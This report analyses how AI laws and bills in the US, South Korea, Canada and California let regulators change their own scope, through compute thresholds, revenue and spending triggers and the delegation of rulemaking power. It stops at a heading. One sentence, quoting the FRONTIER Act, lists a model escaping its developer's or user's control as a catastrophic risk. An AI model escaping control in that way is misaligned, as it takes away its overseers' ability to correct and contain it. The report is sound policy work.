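# How much discretion a technical AI regulator should have to redraw its own scope

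## What does it mean for a regulator to redraw its own scope?

The scope of a regulator is the set of models, companies or uses that its rules cover. Any law on advanced AI has to define that set, and the main laws on the most capable models do so with a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model. Because the technology moves faster than legislatures usually do, lawmakers also have to decide whether anyone else may later change the threshold or what it measures. If they give that power to the regulator, it decides at least in part whom it regulates.

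### Where a regulator's power comes from

Congress creates an American regulator, or agency, by passing a law called the enabling statute, which sets out what the agency may do and where its authority stops. The Supreme Court said in a 2022 case, cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025), that agencies "possess only the authority that Congress has provided."

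That authority often includes the power to make binding rules. Lawyers call this grant of power "delegation", and a valid rule binds companies and courts as a statute would. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* gives the usual reasons for delegation, which are that agencies have technical expertise and that Congress can still amend the statute or repeal the rule. Critics usually object that the officials who write rules answer to voters less directly than members of Congress do.

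The LSU Law Center's *Notice-and-Comment Rule Making* gives an example from food law. Congress might pass an enabling statute that directs the Food and Drug Administration to prevent the sale of food packed under insanitary conditions. The agency then has to define "insanitary", perhaps by setting the number of insect parts it will allow in a pound of butter.

An agency normally makes a binding rule through a procedure called notice and comment. It publishes the proposed rule and cites the legal authority for it. It then takes public comments, typically for at least 30 days, and publishes a final rule with its reasons and its responses to the comments. The rule usually takes effect at least 30 days later. The White House reviews significant rules before publication. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) collected agencies' estimates of how long the whole process takes,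 which ran from six months to more than four years. An agency can skip some or all of the steps for "good cause", such as an emergency.

A term like "frontier model" can therefore have two legal definitions. The statutory definition is part of the law, and only the legislature can amend it. The agency writes the regulatory definition, which is usually more detailed, and can amend it through further rulemaking. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that an agency can clarify or interpret a statutory definition but generally cannot override it. Much of the dispute over an AI regulator's discretion is about which parts of the definition lawmakers put in the statute and which they leave to the agency.

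### Training compute and the frontier

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer's computers perform while training a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single calculation such as one multiplication. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, compares the total to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. The totals are large enough to be written as powers of ten. The number 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as large.

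A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for "particularly capable general-purpose AI", a definition that works in conversation but is hard to enforce. Legislators have mostly used a threshold of training compute instead. The European Union's AI Act sets it at 10^25 FLOP, while California, New York and Illinois use 10^26, as Maldonado notes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Developers can estimate this compute before training begins, so they know early whether a law will apply to them. But compute is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for the risk that worries legislators. The Institute for Law & AI warns that definitions built on nested proxies are especially likely to drift from their purpose.

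### Six ways to change scope

The simplest way for a regulator to redraw its scope is to change a numerical threshold. For example, raising a threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would exclude some models, and lowering it would include others. The United States repeatedly changed the threshold in its export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s. Those controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, in millions of operations per second, and ordinary commercial machines kept exceeding the threshold.

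Replacing the measure goes further than changing the number. The supercomputer controls eventually needed a new metric because the old one had become obsolete, and for several years the controls were, in the Institute for Law & AI's judgment, ineffective at best. Candidates to replace training compute already exist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a frontier system as one whose performance on broad benchmarks is no more than a year behind the state of the art. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing compute regimes and finds that none attaches an obligation to inference, the computation a model performs when it answers a query. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers giving a regulator power to update the criteria that bring a model under regulation, but expects even that to be difficult. A power to change the number does not necessarily include a power to replace the measure,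 and a regulator with only the first could end up adjusting a number that no longer tracks anything important.

Some laws apply based on how people use a system, regardless of the size of its model. A regulator expands the scope of such a law by adding a category of use. If a statute covers AI in hiring and lending, for instance, the regulator might add medical triage. The law would then cover every product in the new category, including many that run on small, cheap models.

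In a designation, the regulator decides that a particular company or model falls within scope, whether or not it meets the general test. American law tends to handle such decisions differently from rules. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, the statute that governs agency procedure, separates rule making from adjudication, the process by which an agency issues an order in a particular matter. The distinction is imperfect, since the Act's definition of a rule also includes statements of "particular applicability". A designation can be quicker and better targeted than a rule, but it leaves one firm to face the regulator without the rest of its industry on its side.

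A regulator can also change its scope by reinterpreting a vague word in its statute. A federal energy statute covers "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Department of Energy issued a rule that read the phrase to include motors of up to three horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to be small. A federal court found the phrase ambiguous and upheld the rule in 2011, deferring to the department under a doctrine that the Supreme Court has since abandoned. The *Administrative Procedure Act* also lets an agency explain its reading of a law in an interpretive rule, which does not require notice and comment but does not bind anyone as a full rule does.

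Finally, a regulator can exempt something that the law already covers. In the United States, an agency must normally wait at least 30 days before a new rule takes effect, but not if the rule grants an exemption or "relieves a restriction". Raising a compute threshold would presumably qualify too, so an agency may be able to narrow its scope slightly faster than it can widen it.

Two other kinds of change are easy to confuse with these six. The first is a change in duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that policymakers consider letting agencies expand the criteria for which incidents developers must report. That would add to the duties of companies the law already covers without bringing in new ones. The second is drift, in which the law's scope changes without anyone deciding to change it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used to train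 AI models, projected that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP would grow from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030. A law with a fixed threshold will therefore change in scope even if regulators are barred from changing the threshold.

### A scale of discretion

Any of the six changes can be easy or hard for a regulator to make, depending on how much of the decision the legislature has kept. The regulator's discretion can range from none to complete.

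| Step | Who can change scope | If the legislature does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the legislature | Scope stays as it is |
| 2 | The legislature, after the regulator recommends a change | Scope stays as it is |
| 3 | The regulator proposes, and the legislature must approve | Scope stays as it is |
| 4 | The regulator decides, unless the legislature objects | The change takes effect |
| 5 | The regulator decides, within criteria or bounds in the statute | The change takes effect |
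| 6 | The regulator decides freely | The change takes effect |

The largest jump is between steps 3 and 4, where the effect of legislative inaction reverses. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) treats the effect of inaction as a significant consideration in choosing between an approval procedure and a disapproval procedure. Because legislatures are busy, even a proposal that most members support can fail for lack of floor time.

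Step 2 is usually a reporting requirement, in which the statute specifies which official must report, to whom, by when and on what. California's SB 53 is roughly at this step, because it requires an annual reassessment of its definitions but does not let the regulator amend them. Step 3 is rarer. The REINS Act, a bill that has been introduced in Congress repeatedly but never enacted, would apply it to every major federal rule. Each rule could take effect only after both chambers passed a resolution of approval and the President signed it.

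At step 4 the regulator typically reports its decision and waits for a fixed period, such as 45 days, while the legislature considers whether to object. Until 1983, many US statutes let one chamber of Congress, or even one committee, cancel an agency's action by a vote. The Supreme Court ended that in *INS v. Chadha*, which held that Congress can override an agency only by passing a law. The President can veto that law, and is likely to if the White House supported the agency's action, in which case the objectors need two-thirds of both chambers. In the United States, step 4 is therefore closer to step 5 than its wording suggests. The two steps also overlap in practice, because the Congressional Review Act already gives Congress a fast track for overturning agency rules in general.

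Step 5 covers a wide range of powers. A statute may list factors for the regulator to weigh, or set a floor and a ceiling for the threshold. It may also allow changes in only one direction. Under a raise-only power, for example, the regulator can raise a threshold to cover fewer models but can't lower it to cover more. The final text of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let an agency set only the numerical value of the compute thresholds in its definition. If the criteria are as loose as "the public interest", a power formally at step 5 will work much like one at step 6.

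Pure examples of step 6 are hard to find in American law, partly because the Constitution requires Congress to give an agency some guiding principle along with any power to make rules. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, came fairly close. It told the Department of Commerce to define the technical conditions that would trigger reporting, and to update them "as needed on a regular basis". The federal pesticide statute, an older example, defines "pest" to include organisms that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency "declares to be a pest".

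A single law can place different parts of a regulator's scope at different steps. SB 1047 put its compute threshold at step 5, but it also exempted any model that cost $100 million or less to train, and only a new statute could have changed that figure. How much discretion an AI regulator has therefore depends on the kind of change.

### One model under two thresholds

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose model with 6×10^25 FLOP. This is a realistic size, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, took about 6.4×10^25, though it labels the estimate low-precision. One law applies above 10^25 FLOP and another above 10^26. The model used six times the first threshold and 60 percent of the second, so the company falls under only the first law.

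If the first regulator raises its threshold to 10^26, its law will no longer cover the company. The second regulator could bring the company under its law by lowering its threshold to 5×10^25, unless it is only allowed to raise it. The company knows how much training compute it used, but outsiders may not. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring training compute from benchmark scores, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, an estimate for this model could fall anywhere from about 2.7×10^25 to 1.3×10^26, so without access to the company's records, the second regulator could not be sure whether the model was above its threshold.

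Now suppose both regulators replace compute with the test from *Frontier AI Auditing*. If the model performs near the top of the field at release, both laws cover it. They stop covering it once it has fallen more than a year behind, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

A new category of use would bring only the company's products for that use within scope. If a regulator adds medical triage to a list of regulated uses and the company sells a triage tool to hospitals, that tool comes within scope at any level of compute.

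Designation matters only under the second law, because the first already applies to this model. The second regulator could designate this model but not a rival trained with the same amount of compute.

Reinterpretation could have the same result with less notice. Say the second law counts compute "used to train" a model, and the company spent a further 5×10^25 FLOP generating artificial text for the model to learn from. If the regulator interprets the phrase to include that compute, the total rises to 1.1×10^26 FLOP, which puts the company over the threshold. An exemption would be useful only under the first law, where the company might get one by showing that its model is much less capable than its compute implies.

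The company's options for opposing a change, such as the cut from 10^26 to 5×10^25, depend on the step. At steps 1 to 3, the cut cannot take effect unless the legislature acts, so the company only needs to delay legislative action. At step 4, the company needs the legislature to block the cut before the waiting period ends. At step 5, its best chances are the comment period and then a lawsuit arguing that the regulator ignored the statute's criteria. At step 6, it can still file comments and challenge the regulator's reasoning in court, but the statute sets no criteria to hold the regulator to.

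## How quickly do legal definitions of advanced AI go out of date?

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to American policy. It was a placeholder until the Department of Commerce could write a fuller technical definition, and no known model had reached it. In September 2024, the Institute for Law & AI still put the most capable models at 5×10^25 FLOP or less. The Institute suggests that the gap was partly intentional, because a model above 10^26 would be a significant step into unknown territory.

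### The first three years of 10^26

Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* forecast that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. The first known model to do so, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4.6×10^26 FLOP. President Trump had revoked the executive order a month earlier. As far as is publicly known, nobody released a model above the threshold while the order was in force.

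By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but only two above 10^26. The second was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for that model speculative. xAI's Grok 4 followed in July at about 5×10^26, and in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. In May 2026, Sexton wrote that "only a handful" of models exceeded 10^26, but relied on Epoch AI's 2025 figures.

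People outside the companies may not be able to count reliably how many models now exceed 10^26 operations of compute. In August 2026, Epoch AI's table of model capabilities had no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5, which were among its highest-scoring models. Any of the three could be above that level.

Projections are much higher. In its median scenario, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The figures are about 10 and 61 if investment stalls, and about 80 and 528 if it booms. Epoch AI counts only models with a new training run of their own, so a law that treated every later version as a separate model would cover more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold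 of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

### Too many models and too few

A definition is over-inclusive if it covers models that do not pose the problem lawmakers had in mind, and under-inclusive if it misses models that do. A fixed compute threshold can become both at once. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so a threshold set at the frontier soon covers models well behind it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that regulators would then spend scarce expertise on the wrong models while the compliance burden spread to more companies. Training methods that need less compute also let strong models fall below the same threshold.

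A fixed compute threshold can come to cover too few models or too many, and two versions of California's SB 1047 each addressed one of these problems. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP or if developers could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The performance test was meant to catch powerful models that needed little compute. Critics said the bill would stifle innovation, and the final version dropped the performance test. It covered a new model only if training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million. The cost condition would have exempted more models as computing prices fell. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $30 million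 in three years.

The May draft's test would also have been hard to apply. It measured performance against that of a model trained above 10^26 FLOP in 2024, but no developer is known to have released one that year. Anyone using the test would have had to guess how a hypothetical model would have scored.

### Why compute loses its link to capability

Better algorithms and better data keep reducing the training compute developers need to reach a given level of performance. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C FLOP today will take C/g^t after t years. Many estimates put g at about 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three between roughly 3 and 4, including a guess of 4 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If g is 3, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26/27, or about 3.7×10^24 FLOP,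 in three years.

Some newer estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of capability with less compute than any earlier model. A line fitted to those models suggests that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

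| Yearly fall in compute needed | What now takes 10^26 FLOP takes, after three years | Time until it takes 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3×10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7×10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 10^23 | 1 year |
| 50-fold | 8×10^20 | 7 months |

The estimates vary so much because developers often keep their training compute secret and because benchmarks rarely stay useful long enough to show a trend. It is also unclear what the estimates measure. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed key innovations one at a time from small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

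Much of the remaining efficiency gain from better algorithms seems to appear only in large training runs. In experiments, the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. If the pattern holds, a developer with a small budget gains less from better algorithms than the headline rates imply. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, far below any legal threshold, so applying the pattern to models near those thresholds is a long extrapolation.

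Some models already match the capabilities of others trained with far more compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, took 9.7×10^24 FLOP to train, about a fiftieth of its speculative figure for Grok 4. Yet the DeepSeek model scores 149.7 on Epoch AI's composite index of capabilities, against 147.1 for Grok 4. The confidence intervals overlap, so it is safer to call the two level. The DeepSeek model is just under the EU's compute threshold and far under the American one.

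Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one, can widen the gap. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the large model's capabilities and took only 3 percent of the compute. If a law counts only the compute that went into the small model, it leaves out the compute that went into the large model it was trained to imitate.

Developers have also moved computation from training to use. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Such models do better with more computation per query, which a training threshold does not count. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the method also cut the compute needed in pre-training, normally the largest stage of training, to roughly a tenth for the same performance. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5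 on many useful tasks despite using less training compute, although its point estimates for the two models are too close and too rough to show that GPT-5 used less. It expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs, so training compute may regain some of its value as a proxy.

These methods also make training compute harder to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute spent repeating work after a failed training run, or on experimental techniques that achieve nothing. If a model keeps learning after release, its training has no obvious end. Two states could set the same compute threshold but answer these questions differently, so that one law covers a model the other leaves out.

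Anyone who updates a compute threshold therefore has to decide what it should track. To keep up with frontier training compute that grows fivefold a year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to rise to 1.25×10^28 after three years. To stay at a fixed level of capability while the compute required falls threefold a year, it would have to drop to 3.7×10^24, which is more than 3,000 times lower than the first figure. A power only to raise the threshold permits just the first adjustment. That suits a law meant to cover the newest models, but not one aimed at a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, because the danger remains when the capability takes less compute.

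### How the supercomputer threshold wore out

American export controls on supercomputers went through a similar cycle. They measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In November 1997, Congress passed a law, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code, that required prior approval for certain exports of computers above 2,000 MTOPS. The President could set a different level but had to justify it to Congress.

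The executive branch announced an increase in July 1999. In August 2000, the President set the level for countries such as Russia and China at 28,000 MTOPS, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) added that level to the regulations in October, along with a level of 45,000 for a less sensitive group of countries. Three months later, the Bureau's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) raised the 28,000 level to 85,000, which the Bureau counted as the President's sixth revision of the controls. In January 2002, the level rose to 190,000 (GAO, 2002). That was 95 times the number in the 1997 law, an average increase of about threefold a year.

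The President could evidently change the threshold quickly, but GAO found problems with his justifications. The law required him to consider whether other countries could supply similar computers, what military uses such computers might have and how those uses would affect national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that the report on the July 1999 increase did not fully address what the statute required. GAO later said it could not assess the new levels because the administration had justified them with the terms "widely available" and "uncontrollable" without clearly defining either. IT World Canada reported that GAO also judged the 2002 increase inadequately justified.

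By then the measure itself was failing. The Bush administration had told Congress that foreign buyers could link many small computers into a cluster as powerful as a supercomputer. A limit on the speed of each machine does little to stop a buyer who can combine several slower ones, wherever the limit is set. The 2002 increase was the last under the old formula, according to GAO (2006). The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed on a new formula in December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) adopted it the following April, replacing MTOPS with a weighted count of trillions of floating-point operations per second. The limit under the new measure also needed updating, and the Bureau raised it again in 2016.

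### Capability, risk and company size

A law could instead cover models that reach some level of capability, regardless of how much compute they took to train. Better training methods would then not make the definition under-inclusive. The Institute for Law & AI's main objection is that capability is much harder to measure than compute. Benchmarks that capture what a general-purpose model can do are notoriously difficult to build, and developers generally cannot run them until they have trained the model, which is too late for rules about training.

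A fixed capability threshold also covers more models every year. If a law had set its threshold at Grok 4's score in July 2025, GPT-5.4 mini, the small version of an OpenAI flagship, would have passed it eight months later. Whether that makes the definition too broad depends on the law's purpose. If Grok 4's abilities were dangerous enough to regulate, the small model's probably are too.

A risk-based definition is closest to what lawmakers care about. The executive order had one alongside its compute threshold, covering models that perform well at tasks posing "a serious risk to security". In principle, such a definition can leave out a capable model that is demonstrably safe, and it has no number to go out of date. But risk is even harder to measure than capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous property brings a model under regulation, developers have a reason not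 to look for one. They also argue that a main purpose of regulating frontier models is to find out which properties are dangerous, so a law that applies only after someone has found them would start too late.

The Institute describes a variant that uses unfamiliarity as the test. American chemicals law treats a substance as new if it is not on a list kept by the Environmental Protection Agency. An AI law could similarly cover a model until regulators understand it. That would keep the definition current, but it would give the regulator a great deal of discretion over scope, because the regulator would have to decide when it understood a model well enough.

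Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather define the company than the model. Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. A law that covers companies can address risks that are not tied to any one model, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm or sabotage by an employee. It also does not need to specify when an updated model counts as a new one, because a company could report any major new capabilities at regular intervals.

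Supporters of a trigger based on a company's research spending expect it to need far fewer updates than a compute threshold, because companies change more slowly than models. Spending figures only partly support this. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training frontier models multiplies by 3.5 each year, which is not much slower than the growth in compute. Total research budgets may grow more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, less than a doubling. A $1 billion trigger would still need to rise over time, but legislators can follow the budgets of a few large companies more easily than changes in training methods.

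One objection is that a developer could split its spending among several legal entities to stay under the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice among so few firms.

The more serious objection is that the trigger will miss companies that spend little, even if dangerous capabilities spread to them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules, which seems right, but they admit they have no very good answer for risky models behind the frontier.

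### New numbers and new measures

Changing a threshold's number is enough as long as some number would still separate the models that should be regulated from those that shouldn't. If a threshold now covers too many models only because the frontier has moved up, raising it removes the older, weaker models and keeps the new ones. Similarly, a higher spending trigger would account for growth in company budgets.

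Changing a compute threshold works less well when capable models take less compute to train. A regulator could cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro by lowering the threshold below 9.7×10^24 FLOP, but any threshold that low would also cover GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took about four times as much compute, and its November 2024 version scores 20 points lower on the capabilities index. The regulator could separate the two models by adding a benchmark test, but not if it had the power to change only the compute threshold.

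The law's compute total excludes distillation and the computation done when a model is used, so changing the threshold would not cover them. Covering them requires either a broader definition of compute or a different measure. A company-based trigger covers some distillation, because a developer that trains both the large model and the small one pays for both. It does not cover an outsider with a small budget who trains a model on the large model's outputs.

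Replacing a measure can also take a long time. A little over four years passed between the last increase in the MTOPS threshold and the new formula. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, it falls by a factor of 81 in four years.

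## Which American and other national AI laws let someone change who is covered?

Legislatures that regulate advanced AI have mostly kept the power to change scope for themselves. South Korea's law is the clearest exception among those now in force. In the United States, an executive order gave the Department of Commerce a broad power to change scope for less than fifteen months. California legislators wrote a narrower power into two bills, but the governor vetoed one, and legislators removed the power from the other before passing it. A bill now in Congress would let a regulator narrow the law's scope but not widen it.

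### Thresholds set by the executive

Executive Order 14110 required the Department of Commerce to "define, and thereafter update as needed" the technical conditions that would trigger reporting. Besides the interim threshold of 10^26 operations, the order set one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences and also covered large computing clusters. Commerce had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, but did not need their agreement. Commerce could raise or lower any of the numbers, or replace compute with another measure, so the order comes very close to step 6.

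Commerce barely used this power. In September 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for models and raised the networking speed in the definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The Bureau had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives the executive a similar power on a firmer legal footing. The Act imposes safety duties on companies whose AI systems reach a level of cumulative training compute "prescribed by Presidential Decree". The legislature chose the measure and left the number to the executive. The decree sets it at 10^26 FLOP and adds conditions about how advanced and how risky the system is. The cabinet must deliberate on any change to the decree, but the National Assembly does not have to vote on it. Because the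 Act sets no range for the number, this part of the law is close to step 6.

The Act has a separate category of "high-impact" AI, which it defines by use, so it can cover a small model whatever its training compute. The Act lists areas of use such as medical devices, hiring and loan screening, and lets a decree add others that significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. That condition puts the power to add uses at step 5.

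Canada's government proposed to leave even more to the executive. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a bill introduced in 2022, would have regulated "high-impact systems", defined as those that met criteria "established in regulations". The cabinet would have written those regulations after Parliament passed the law, so members would have voted without knowing which systems it covered. In 2023, the responsible minister proposed amendments that listed seven classes of system, including those used in hiring, health care and policing, and let the cabinet change the list. The amendments would have moved the bill from step 6 to step 5. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued.

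### How California narrowed the power

Versions of California's SB 1047 differed on who could update its scope and how much they could change. A 2024 California State Assembly committee analysis describes amendments that would have let a new Frontier Model Division update the definition of a "covered model" from 2027. The final text gave this power to the state's Government Operations Agency and limited it to the compute thresholds. The agency would have issued new thresholds by January 2027 and every year after that, and each change would have needed approval from a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

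The agency could have raised or lowered the compute thresholds, but lowering them would have added few models, because most models trained with much less than 10^26 FLOP would not have met the statute's $100 million cost condition. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047 placed obligations on compute providers and auditors as well as developers, and only the legislature could have changed which kinds of business had duties.

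An early version of its successor, SB 53, included a similar power. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the Attorney General could update the definition of a "large developer" through rulemaking so that the bill stayed "responsive to technological advancements". A later Assembly analysis lists the removal of that power among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The same changes narrowed the bill's scope by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluding foundation models below the compute threshold. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030.

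SB 53 keeps only a duty to give advice. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend "whether and how to update" the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider the thresholds in federal law and international standards, input from companies, academics and others, and whether a developer could tell before training a model that the law would apply. The recommendations can cover what is measured as well as the threshold number, which is more than SB 1047's agency could have changed. But the legislature can ignore them, so SB 53 is at step 2.

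New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives the state's regulator power to make rules. The regulator could presumably use that power to decide, for example, which operations count toward the total of 10^26, but not to change that number. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect on the same date, also sets its compute threshold in the statute, where the General Assembly can amend it. Both laws therefore give regulators little discretion over the numbers.

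### Federal bills that keep the decision in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing program. It uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and allows a new definition only if Congress approves it by joint resolution, which puts the Act at step 3. A joint resolution has to pass both chambers and go to the President, just as a bill does, so the clause gives Congress no new power. It does prevent the department from changing the definition alone.

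Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House discussion draft from June 2026. It is a much broader package, with sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. It defines a frontier model by the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. The law would cover developers of such models that earned more than $50 million in the previous calendar year, with heavier duties for those that earned more than $500 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that these definitions largely match those in the state laws, apart from the lower revenue threshold.

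The draft would have a Center for AI Standards and Innovation license the organizations that audit developers. If the audits revealed a problem, the Center could recommend "legislative, regulatory, or administrative actions" to Congress. It would also report every year on new model capabilities that matter for security. This is step 2, but weaker than in California, because the Center would not have to give its view on the definitions by a set date.

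The draft instead relies on expiry dates to prompt Congress to revisit the law. The provision that creates the Center would end after three years. The preemption clause, which overrides state laws aimed at the development of AI models, would also end after three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft. If Congress did nothing, the states would regain the power to set the scope of their own laws. Congress would therefore have a reason to act by a known date, but it would not have to update the threshold when it did.

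### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026, H.R. 9925), which takes a different approach to scope. It would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise its thresholds. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
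|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish a safety framework; have a yearly audit; register |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Hire a licensed organization to assess its safety measures continuously |

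The revenue and spending figures include affiliated companies and cover the previous 36 months. That makes the spending test for the large tier lower than the trigger of $1 billion in one year that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. The bill counts spending regardless of how a company accounts for it.

These tests close a gap in the June draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post from the Canary Institute, points out that the draft would have exempted a company with plenty of capital but no revenue, however large its models. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company enters the lowest tier as soon as it starts training a large enough model, even if it sells nothing.

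Under the bill, the Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" the compute threshold or the revenue and spending amounts. Because a developer has to pass both financial tests to reach a higher tier, raising either amount can only shrink that tier. The Under Secretary would have to use notice and comment but would not need the approval of Congress. The bill is therefore at step 5 for narrowing scope and step 1 for widening it.

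The bill requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold at the level "best calculated" to cover the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and to leave out the rest. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

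When setting the level, the Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithms and hardware, the cost of building models, inflation and the expected effect on "entities subject to sections 5 and 6". The last factor looks like a drafting mistake because it omits section 4, which contains the lower tiers' duties. Those tiers include many of the developers that a higher compute threshold would release. Section 5 covers only very large developers, and section 6 makes each tier's duties cumulative. The reference may be left over from an earlier numbering, since the bill also refers to its numbered definitions by letter.

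At least once every two years, the Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds, decide "whether an increase is warranted" and publish the decision and its basis. A change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication of the final rule, and it would apply only to obligations that arise afterward. A six-month rulemaking, the fastest among the agency estimates that Van Arsdale and Frazier collected, would therefore take about a year to change who is covered. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow 25-fold in the two years allowed between reviews.

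The bill is less clear about whether the Under Secretary could reverse an increase, though its sponsors could settle this by adding a sentence. Suppose a rule raises the compute threshold to 10^27, and new evidence shows that models at 3×10^26 are dangerous. On one reading, the Under Secretary could only ever increase the number, so the mistake would stand until Congress corrected it. On another, the Under Secretary could lower the threshold to 3×10^26. The bill authorizes an increase in the quantity "specified" in its definitions, which is 10^26, and 3×10^26 would still be an increase over that. Agencies can also generally repeal their own rules through notice and comment, which would restore 10^26. The instruction to set the threshold at the best level supports the second reading, but the review clause supports the first, because it covers only increases.

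### Other ways to change scope under the bill

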